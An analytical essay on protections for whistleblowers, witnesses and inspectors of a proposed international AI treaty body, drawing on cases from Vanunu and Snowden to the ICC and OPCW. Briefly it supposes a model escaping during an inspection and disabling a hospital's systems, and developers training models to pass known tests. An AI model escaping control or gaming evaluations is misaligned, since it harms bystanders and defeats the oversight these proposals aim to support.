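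Whistleblowers may not be safe even if they leave their country before speaking out. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave details of the country's secret weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, abducted him and took him back to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial, and he served 18 years in prison.

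### Article X against a hostile government

Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty or its inspection rules protects informants from their own governments. Article X of their draft AI treaty tries to fill this gap. For example, an engineer in State A might discover a banned training run at her laboratory, copy a page of logs and send it to the treaty's technical body. State A could then deny that it retaliates against anyone and charge her with stealing trade secrets.

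Article X covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers, officials and anyone else with material information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It also sensibly covers relatives and close associates who help the source or are at risk because of her, since a government that cannot find the source may arrest her relatives. However, the source must have acted in good faith and supplied "credible information", and the draft does not say who decides this. The technical body should be able to certify, with her consent, that she is a protected source. Courts could then give the certificate the same weight they must give the UN Secretary-General's finding on an official's immunity.

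The ban on retaliation includes dismissal, blacklisting, imprisonment and "civil or criminal actions", so its wording covers the trade-secrets charge. State A would reply that it prosecutes everyone who copies confidential logs. California's labour code, as published by FindLaw, has a useful rule for disputes between AI companies and their staff. Once an employee shows that her protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A treaty could apply the same test to prosecutions. The test would defeat a sudden tax charge, but perhaps not the charge of copying logs, if State A does prosecute everyone who copies them. The treaty should therefore also exempt any copying that a source reasonably needed to prove the violation.

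Article X makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation of the agreement, but the Executive Council decides whether a violation has occurred. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that it had mistreated one of its own engineers. A panel of judges from other countries would be a better choice to decide these cases.

Article X also voids non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements that would prevent a report. Such agreements put pressure on AI staff. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and the company backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). But voiding contracts would not stop State A from classifying the training run and charging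 the engineer under its state-secrets law. Its judges might follow that law unless parliament had amended it, so members should have to amend such laws before they join.

Anonymous reporting may protect a whistleblower better than legal protections, because a state cannot prosecute someone it cannot identify. The content of a report can still identify her. If 40 people know where the chips are, 12 know how many there are and three know when the training began, a report containing all three facts leaves at most three suspects. The verification body should keep such details out of its accusation and confirm them with its own measurements.

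The draft requires that the United States and China receive all the technical body's information, which could undo this protection. If State A is one of those two countries, the engineer's report would go to the government she is accusing. The treaty should state that the duty to protect a source's identity takes priority over this requirement.

Article IX creates a similar problem for witnesses by letting a researcher's home state oversee interviews. Iraqi scientists faced this kind of supervision before the 2003 war, and many insisted on having an official or a tape recorder in the room. By 7 March that year, UN inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. An AI body should interview everyone at a site alone and for about the same length of time, so that a long conversation does not identify the person who talked.

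### Asylum and extradition

If the engineer is no longer safe in State A, Article X requires other members to offer her and her family asylum or humanitarian protection, provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their journey. The escape of Edward Snowden, a contractor who revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, shows why the documents matter. In June 2013 the United States charged him and cancelled his passport. An Ecuadorean consul issued him a safe-conduct pass, but Ecuador's president said the consul had no authority to issue it. Snowden spent more than five weeks in a Moscow airport before Russia let him stay, which made it easier for his critics to call him a traitor.

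A document from the AI body would work better if every member agreed in advance to accept it. State A's border guards could still arrest the engineer on the trade-secrets charge, so ideally she would leave before State A knew about her report.

Scher and colleagues cite two American laws as precedents for asylum. A 1949 law let in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Both show that a government can move quickly when it wants someone's knowledge. They are weaker precedents for a right to asylum, because the United States chose whom to admit and an informant with little to offer could not demand entry.

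The 1951 Refugee Convention creates rights only for people who fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. It does not list whistleblowing as a ground for protection. Scher and colleagues concede that governments may need to amend the convention or add a supplementary agreement to cover reports about AI.

Some courts have interpreted "political opinion" broadly. In 2000 Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held that a Ukrainian businessman had expressed a political opinion by complaining about widespread corruption among officials. An engineer who exposed her government's secret training run could make a similar argument. The argument would be harder to make for an engineer who exposed a private company, unless she could show that the government was protecting the company.

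State A's choice of charge also matters here, because the convention excludes people who have committed a serious non-political crime before reaching the country of refuge. State A would argue that stealing a laboratory's secrets is such a crime. The humanitarian protection in Article X could avoid this dispute over definitions, but each country would decide what the protection included and how long it lasted.

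State A may request the engineer's extradition while State B is considering her asylum claim. The asylum authorities would decide whether she risked persecution, and the extradition court would decide whether the request met the treaty's conditions. State B should decide the asylum claim first, because the Refugee Convention forbids returning refugees to a place where their life or freedom would be threatened for one of the reasons it lists. British law bars extradition until such a claim has been finally decided. The engineer could spend that time in custody. If her asylum claim failed, she could still raise the ordinary grounds for refusing extradition, such as the risk of an unfair trial.

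Even if she won, another country might not consider itself bound by State B's decision. The EU has partly solved this among its own members. In 2024 its highest court ruled that Germany could not extradite a Turkish citizen to Turkey while Italy still recognised him as a refugee. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule for all its members. It should also require them to treat a good-faith report to the body as a political opinion, and not to count copying necessary evidence as a serious crime.

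### Witness protection at the ICC and the UN

The International Criminal Court has tried to protect witnesses from hostile governments for two decades. It can hide a witness's name, distort her face and voice in court, or hear her in private. If that is not enough, it can move her and her family to another country. The court has no territory, so it relies on relocation agreements with governments, and most of its members have never signed one.

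This system came under severe strain in Kenya. The ICC charged William Ruto, who later became the country's deputy president, over violence after the 2007 election. Judges ended the case in April 2016 for lack of evidence. The prosecutor said that 17 witnesses who had agreed to testify had stopped cooperating, and blamed intimidation and bribery. Another man, Meshack Yebei, disappeared in December 2014 and was later found dead. The ICC had offered to move him out of his home area, although prosecutors also suspected him of helping to corrupt witnesses. People who relocate have to give up their jobs, friends and often their names, so some will refuse until it is too late to protect them.

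The ICC brought three witnesses to The Hague from prison in Congo to testify for the defence in a militia trial. In 2011 they implicated President Joseph Kabila in an attack on a village, then applied for asylum in the Netherlands. The ICC's judges would not return them until the Dutch authorities had considered their claims. The Netherlands eventually rejected the claims, citing suspicions that the men had committed serious crimes, and sent them back in July 2014, after three years in custody. An AI body should therefore settle where witnesses will live before asking them to accuse a head of state.

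The UN mostly relies on publicity to protect people who cooperate with it on human rights. Since 2010 the Secretary-General has published a yearly report on reprisals against them. The 2018 report named 38 countries and the 2023 report named 40, so publicity has not obviously reduced reprisals, though better reporting could hide a decline. The reports also leave out cases where publication would put someone in more danger.

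A country named for reprisals faces no automatic penalty. Chinese officials stopped the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport in September 2013 on her way to human-rights training in Geneva, and she died in custody the following March. When campaigners tried to hold a moment of silence for her at the UN Human Rights Council, China blocked it. An AI body should publicly report reprisals too, but it could go further and treat a witness's disappearance as grounds for an immediate inspection.

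### Laws for AI whistleblowers

National AI laws mainly protect people from their employers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that older whistleblower laws fit AI badly because they protect people who report violations of the law, and some dangers that worry AI staff are not yet illegal. Newer laws and bills try to correct this in different ways.

| | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
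|---|---|---|---|
| EU, since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Their employer or the authorities, including the EU's AI Office |
| California, in force | Staff who handle critical safety risks; other employees only for breaches of the law | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law | Public authorities or responsible people in the company |
| US federal bill, pending | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law and failures to respond to specific dangers | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |
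| Article X, proposed | Anyone with material information, plus relatives and associates at risk | Treaty violations and serious risks of human extinction | The treaty's technical body or any member state |

The EU's AI Office has an encrypted reporting tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms a report within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and normally gives feedback within three months. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* notes that whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions anonymously. However, the EU's whistleblower directive does not excuse someone who committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to obtain the information, or override national rules on classified information. The AI Act exempts military systems, so a report about a secret military training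 run would probably fall outside it.

California's law, SB 53, sets a high threshold for reports about dangers that are not illegal. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises this threshold because the harm from a new technology is hard to predict. It adds that the law does not cover contractors, outside evaluators or relatives, and caps the state's fine for retaliation at $10,000. An employee can also sue for damages, which a large company would take more seriously.

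The federal AI whistleblower bill would cover contractors and give whistleblowers six years to bring a claim. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive double her lost pay, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains.

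Neither American text lists an international body among the recipients of protected reports. An employee could report to the Justice Department and hope that it passed the information on, but this would be a poor route for a complaint about the American government. American regulators also accept tips from overseas but have limited power to protect the people who send them, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. A country that joined an AI body should change its own law to protect reports made to that body.

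### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute began with a leak to the technology site The Information, which reported on 1 September that a new OpenAI model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected that the three had given secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's inquiry. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies giving confidential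 information to reporters.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo, the company wrote "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside auditors. It acknowledged that the use of Signal was one of the reasons for the dismissals.

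The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

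Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The company had a legitimate reason to look for a leak of valuable designs, but its refusal to give details leaves other employees unsure what they may tell an investigator. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable whichever side is right. Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

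California's law might protect warnings the researchers gave to their managers, if the warnings met its threshold. It would not clearly protect conversations with METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of the company. Anthropic's approach that autumn was more useful. It told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An AI body should agree on a written list like this before an investigation starts and provide an approved communication channel. For a set period afterwards, the company should need an independent reviewer's approval to dismiss anyone who had worked with the investigators. The reviewer could examine secret evidence and approve the dismissal if the person had leaked information.

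### False and planted informants

The offer of asylum gives people a reason to invent violations. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his story in its case for war, although the CIA did not question him itself until 2004. In February 2003, UN inspectors visited the site he had described and found a wall where the trucks would have had to pass. He admitted in 2011 that he had lied, saying he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

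A government could also plant an informant to trigger an inspection of a rival's data centre, waste one of the 20 inspections that Article X allows each year, or learn how the body treats its sources. The draft guards against this mainly by requiring sources to act in good faith and their information to be credible. The council may also ask for more information before it approves an inspection. Scher and colleagues considered paying whistleblowers but left payments out of the draft, noting that some might see them as paying citizens to betray their countries.

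The body's own staff should question every important source directly, and look for independent evidence, such as chip purchases or electricity use, before they ask for an inspection. Different officials should decide on asylum, based on how much danger a person is in rather than how valuable her information is, so that applicants gain less by exaggerating. The body should also keep sources away from its files, since a planted informant might be more interested in those than in asylum.

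People should lose the protection of Article X for knowingly lying, but not for an honest mistake. Even then, a country could not return someone who lied to a place where they would face torture. When inspectors find nothing, they will not always be able to tell whether the source was wrong or the laboratory moved the chips the night before.

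## Who holds the body itself to account?

If inspectors find an empty hall, it could also be because one of their own team took a bribe to warn the laboratory. The rules that protect honest inspectors would make this hard to prove. Police could not arrest the suspect for official acts or search her laptop, and the body would refuse to say who had known about the visit.

Every protection against politicised prosecution can also hide real wrongdoing. Hiding it is unfair to the victims and dangerous for the body. The ICC and the OPCW have survived attacks largely because friendly governments defended them, and those governments would find it much harder to defend an organisation that covered up bribery or abuse.

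### When should the body lift an immunity?

The UN has a duty to waive an immunity that obstructs justice, but this duty is hard to apply because the Secretary-General must first decide whether a particular prosecution serves justice.

In August 2005 American prosecutors asked Kofi Annan to waive the immunity of Alexander Yakovlev, a Russian who worked in UN procurement, before he was arrested. They alleged that Yakovlev had enriched himself. Annan agreed to the waiver, and Yakovlev pleaded guilty the same day to fraud and money laundering over payments from companies that wanted UN contracts. Tunisia, by contrast, arrested Kartas without first asking for a waiver and did not allege that he had enriched himself. The UN defended his immunity.

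An AI body could look for the same differences. If a state accuses an inspector of taking bribes, the body can usually waive her immunity without exposing her colleagues to prosecution for doing their jobs. A charge of hacking during an authorised test is different because it targets the work the body sent her to do. The body should also ask whether the state prosecutes other people for the same conduct, whether the charge came just before an unwelcome report, and whether prosecutors will show their evidence. None of these signs is conclusive, because a government can plant money in a bank account and police may happen to catch a corrupt inspector just before her report is due.

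The European Parliament regularly decides such cases about its own members. Its legal affairs committee hears the member and looks for signs that the prosecution is meant to damage her political work, without deciding whether she is guilty. The whole parliament then votes. The committee's test would suit an AI body, but a vote by member states would not, because the accusing government could lobby the others.

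The ICC comes closer to using an independent panel. Only an absolute majority of its judges can waive the immunity of a judge or the prosecutor, although the prosecutor decides for the prosecutor's staff. There is a good case for taking decisions about immunity away from the head of an AI body. A director might protect a colleague to avoid a scandal, or hand over an unpopular inspector to please a large contributor. Three retired judges, none from the accusing state or the inspector's country, would have less to gain either way.

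The director should claim immunity for an accused inspector at once, because a panel would take longer to act and she may already be in custody. The panel should then decide on any waiver, perhaps within 30 days. It can still waive immunity that the director claimed wrongly, but a waiver is hard to undo once a state has imprisoned the inspector. The panel could limit a waiver to one charge, such as bribery, so that prosecutors could not add others. The founding treaty would also have to require national courts to give the panel's findings the weight that the International Court of Justice gave the Secretary-General's in Cumaraswamy's case.

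### What courts have asked for in return

Most people with a complaint against an international organisation want their job back, their name off a list or compensation for an injury, but the organisation's immunity usually prevents them from suing.

Outside firms supplied two British programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, to the European Space Agency in Germany. When the work ended, they argued that under German law they had become the agency's employees. German courts accepted the agency's immunity and would not hear the claim. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had not violated their right to a court. A material factor was whether they had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights, and the court noted that they could have gone to the agency's appeals board or sued the firms that had hired them out.

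The test has had some effect. In 2009 Belgium's highest court upheld a judgment against the Western European Union, a defence organisation, in a dispute with a former employee. The lower court had denied the organisation immunity after finding that its appeals commission was not independent enough, partly because member governments appointed the commissioners for only two years. But an alternative remedy is not always a condition of immunity. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, who had tried to sue the UN in the Netherlands for failing to protect the victims. The UN kept its immunity even though the relatives had no other way to bring a claim against it.

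Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, challenged the consequences of a UN decision in the EU's courts instead of suing the UN. In 2001 a Security Council committee put him on its list of people linked to al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence. The EU's highest court annulled the European measure against him in 2008 because he had been unable to defend himself. After the EU listed him again, the court ruled in 2013 that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have a sufficient factual basis.

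European governments then had to choose between obeying the Security Council and obeying their own courts, which gave the Council a strong reason to improve its procedure. Since 2006, people on UN sanctions lists had been able to send a removal request to a "focal point" in the UN secretariat. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list, who gathers information and deals directly with the person seeking removal (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026). The first ombudsperson was Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge whom the United States later sanctioned.

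Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless all the committee's members agree within 60 days to reject it, or one of them refers the case to the Council. By 26 September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests and refusing 31 (Malanjum, 2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*). This record shows that an independent reviewer without a court's powers can get names removed. The 70% success rate does not mean that 70% of the list was wrong, because people with weak cases may not bother to apply.

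The office has limits too. In the two cases it completed in the preceding six months, seven states never answered its questions. It had received no new requests in that time, and Malanjum thought many people on the list did not know the office existed. Its mandate also expires unless it is renewed, and the most recent renewal was for 36 months from June 2024.

Fishermen and farmers from Gujarat, India, sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, in US courts over pollution from a coal power plant it had helped finance. The IFC's complaints office had criticised its supervision of the project but could not order it to pay compensation. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that a 1945 statute gives international organisations the same immunity that foreign governments have today, which does not cover commercial activities. The plaintiffs still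 lost, because lower courts found that their case was essentially about conduct in India rather than the United States.

An AI body that relied on that statute could probably be sued in America over a commercial contract. Foreign governments can also be liable for some damage they cause there, so a hospital might have a claim if a model escaped during an inspection and shut down the hospital's computers. The judges pointed out that an organisation's founding treaty can grant broader immunity. If an AI body's treaty does so, it should also give the hospital another place to bring its claim.

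An international organisation can promise a remedy for harm it causes and then not provide one, as the UN did in Haiti. In October 2010 sewage from a camp of Nepalese UN peacekeepers carried cholera into a river, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN's agreement with Haiti called for a claims commission, but nobody set one up. In 2013 the UN rejected thousands of claims, saying they would require a review of political and policy matters. Victims sued in New York and lost in 2016, when an appeals court held that the UN kept its immunity whether or not it had met its duty to offer another way to settle claims. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, apologised that December and announced a $400 million plan, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

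The Haitian victims had a formal right to compensation but no commission to hear their claims or fund to pay them. An AI body should therefore appoint its claims commissioners and obtain its insurance before it runs its first test, while nobody knows who the claimants will be.

### The inquiry into Karim Khan

In May 2024 two ICC employees told the court's internal watchdog about alleged sexual misconduct by the prosecutor, Karim Khan, towards a woman on his staff. The watchdog closed its inquiry after five days because the woman did not want to make a formal complaint. She said she feared retaliation, according to Associated Press' *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work*. A few weeks later Khan requested the warrant for Netanyahu. Khan denies any sexual relationship with the woman, consensual or otherwise.

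The allegations became public that October and were soon entangled with the dispute over the warrant. Some of Khan's supporters suggested that Israel had invented the complaint. Israel's ambassador to the UN said Khan had sought the warrant to distract attention from the complaint, as Quell, Lederer and Amiri (2026) reported in *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations*. Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* (2026) calls both stories misleading. The woman told CNN she had hesitated to come forward because she believed in the court's work and feared harming it.

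In November 2024 the president of the Assembly of States Parties, which oversees the ICC, asked for an outside investigation because people might think the watchdog had a conflict of interest. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services took the case and reported evidence of nonconsensual sexual contact in Khan's office, at his home and on work trips. But its investigators were not asked to decide whether this amounted to misconduct, and they did not say which witnesses they believed.

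Three judges then examined more than 5,000 pages of evidence under the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. In March 2026 they concluded that the UN's findings did not establish misconduct. Just Security's *Before the Assembly* explains that the judges also said several factual disputes needed resolving first, which they could not do because they had heard no witnesses.

The Assembly's bureau, a committee of 21 governments, read the same material and disagreed. On 8 June it suspended Khan after finding that he had a sexual relationship with a subordinate who could not meaningfully consent because of his power over her. It also merged two planned votes, on misconduct and on removal, into one. On 24 July member states removed him by 82 votes to 13, with 15 abstentions. AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026) describes the vote as a secret ballot.

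Khan's lawyer called the process political and unfair. William Schabas, a professor of international law, thinks the bureau should never have decided the facts, because its members vote as their governments instruct. His *Lessons from the Karim Khan Affair and Proposals for Reform* (2026) argues that anger over the Netanyahu warrant surely influenced some of them. Just Security's contributors, who favoured removal and disclose long-standing ties to the court, reply that the Rome Statute leaves the decision to states and that Khan had two years to answer the allegations.

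They have the better argument about the outcome. Governments voted to remove Khan by a wide margin, with 19 votes more than the required absolute majority, and his removal did not affect the warrant, which only judges can withdraw. But because the ballot was secret, it is impossible to know why each government voted as it did. The procedure also served the complainant badly, since she waited more than two years and no one who heard the witnesses ever ruled on their credibility. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, criticised the investigation for its lack of clear factual findings, which he said had the effect of protecting senior officials.

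Schabas proposes that former judges establish the facts, and that governments vote on removal only if those judges find serious misconduct. The ILO's tribunal had asked for much the same protection in Bustani's case. Schabas would also have a group of prosecutors decide by majority whom to investigate, so that a state would gain less by blackmailing or discrediting one of them. An AI body could use both ideas, with several deputies jointly deciding which incidents to investigate.

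Khan's deputies now run the office. Candidates to succeed him can apply until 31 January 2027, and the election is due in December 2027, according to Europa Press' *La Asamblea de Estados Parte inicia el proceso para elegir al nuevo* (2026). Khan has promised a legal challenge. The court's own rules provide no route for one, according to Just Security's *The Future of the Int'l Criminal Court*, but Schabas thinks the ILO's tribunal may eventually review the case.

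A confidential channel for complaints about the candidates will open in February. The Rio Times' *War Crimes Court Weighs Judges, Vetting Gap* (2026) reports that the court used a similar channel for its 2026 election of judges, but the watchdog finished its report after the committee assessing the judicial candidates had completed its own. The committee said it could not reach a firm conclusion on those candidates' moral character. An AI body should not hold an election until the people vetting the candidates have seen every complaint.

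### The inspectors who disagreed about Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack in Douma, near Damascus, killed at least 43 people. The OPCW's fact-finding team reported the following March that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The team had examined two gas cylinders, one on a roof and one on a bed in an apartment with a hole in the ceiling.

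Two months later a leaked document revealed that Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, instead thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. This mattered because the Syrian government had aircraft and the rebels in Douma did not. WikiLeaks then published a June 2018 email in which Brendan Whelan, another inspector, complained that an edited draft misrepresented the team's findings. The two men's supporters accused managers of suppressing evidence, including toxicologists' doubts that chlorine had caused the victims' symptoms.

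Russia and Syria used the leaks to argue that rebels had staged the attack. In January 2020 Henderson addressed a meeting of Security Council members that Russia had organised. Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, who had been dismissed from the post, also sided with the dissenters. In October 2020 Western governments blocked Russia's attempt to have him brief the Council.

An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW into the leaks found that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding team and had played only a minor supporting role. It also found that Whelan had left the organisation in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done. Both men disputed how the OPCW described their work. The director-general, Fernando Arias, said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. He had earlier said that Henderson's assessment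 concerned who was responsible, which the team had no mandate to decide.

Later evidence supports the OPCW's conclusion. The organization's new investigation team used outside experts and computer models to test the theory that the attack was staged, and rejected it before blaming the Syrian air force. After President Bashar al-Assad's fall, medical workers from Douma told journalists that his officials had forced them to deny the attack.

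The dissenters were probably wrong, but the OPCW made their leaks more damaging than they needed to be. Its 2019 report did not mention that an engineer had objected or explain why his colleagues disagreed with him, so when the objection leaked, the omission looked like a cover-up. If the OPCW had published the objection with a reply, Russia could still have quoted the objection, but readers of the report would have seen both.

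### Checks that a hostile state could misuse

An AI body's reports should therefore include dissent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies record objections before a decision, along with whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored them. An independent supervisor would see the full record, while the public would get a summary without the objectors' names. The same system would suit inspectors, although on a team of six, a government might guess who had objected. A government could also instruct its own citizens on the staff to object to every unwelcome finding. The body should publish only objections that identify a specific problem with the evidence, and let the supervisor hear appeals from anyone whose objection it leaves out.

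Outsiders also need to know how inspectors reached their findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an evaluator state the basis for each finding, the exact version of the system it tested and what it did not examine. It also recommends that a separate authority decide who qualifies as an evaluator and keep checking them. These proposals mostly concern American companies, but an international body that hired private evaluators would also need a separate authority to approve and check them.

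Publishing all of the body's methods would help developers and governments cheat. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to pass, and a government that knew how much unexplained electricity use triggered an inspection could stay just below that level. The body could publish its general methods immediately and the detailed tests after it had replaced them. Until then, independent scientists could examine the tests at its headquarters.

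The members of most international organisations appoint a national audit office to check the accounts. An AI body's auditors would have a lot to check, because large computing contracts offer opportunities for corruption like the one Yakovlev took. But auditors on loan from a government could learn from hotel bookings where inspectors were going next. Two audit offices from rival countries should work together and see travel records only after each inspection. Their findings could also help the panel that investigates an accusation against the director.

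For employment disputes, the body could join the ILO's tribunal instead of creating its own, whose judges would depend on the body's members. A case at UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, shows why staff need this protection. Israel accused 19 employees of taking part in the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. UN investigators found no evidence against one and too little against nine. They thought the other nine might have been involved if Israel's material was authentic, but they could not authenticate most of it themselves.

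On 11 November 2026 UNRWA's tribunal annulled the dismissal of one employee, according to Libnanews' *Gaza* (2026). The judge found that UNRWA had neither documented what its head knew at the time nor considered leave as an alternative, although it had cited its donors' confidence as a reason for acting. He did not decide whether the employee had taken part in the attacks. UNRWA may pay the employee twelve months' salary instead of taking him back.

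An AI body under similar pressure should suspend an accused inspector on full pay and remove her access to files while it investigates. This protects the body if the charge is true and limits the harm to her if it is false. A hostile state could still make repeated accusations to keep good inspectors from working, so each suspension should end after a fixed period unless the state has supplied evidence that the investigators can check. If a dismissed inspector appeals, the judges should read any secret files themselves rather than show them to her, since she may be working for a state that wants to see them.

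Companies and individuals need a complaints panel that can order the body to correct a report, delete data or pay compensation. The complaints office available to the fishermen in the World Bank case could not issue such orders, but INTERPOL's review commission can at least order INTERPOL to delete a file. The panel should tell complainants the reasons for a finding against them, but not who supplied the information.

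A laboratory with many lawyers could file a complaint every day of an inspection, so complaints should not stop inspectors from entering a site or copying logs unless the panel finds an immediate danger to people or critical systems. The panel could delay publication for up to two weeks if a company identified a factual error or an unfixed security hole. A longer delay would be safer for the company but might postpone publication until the model was on sale.
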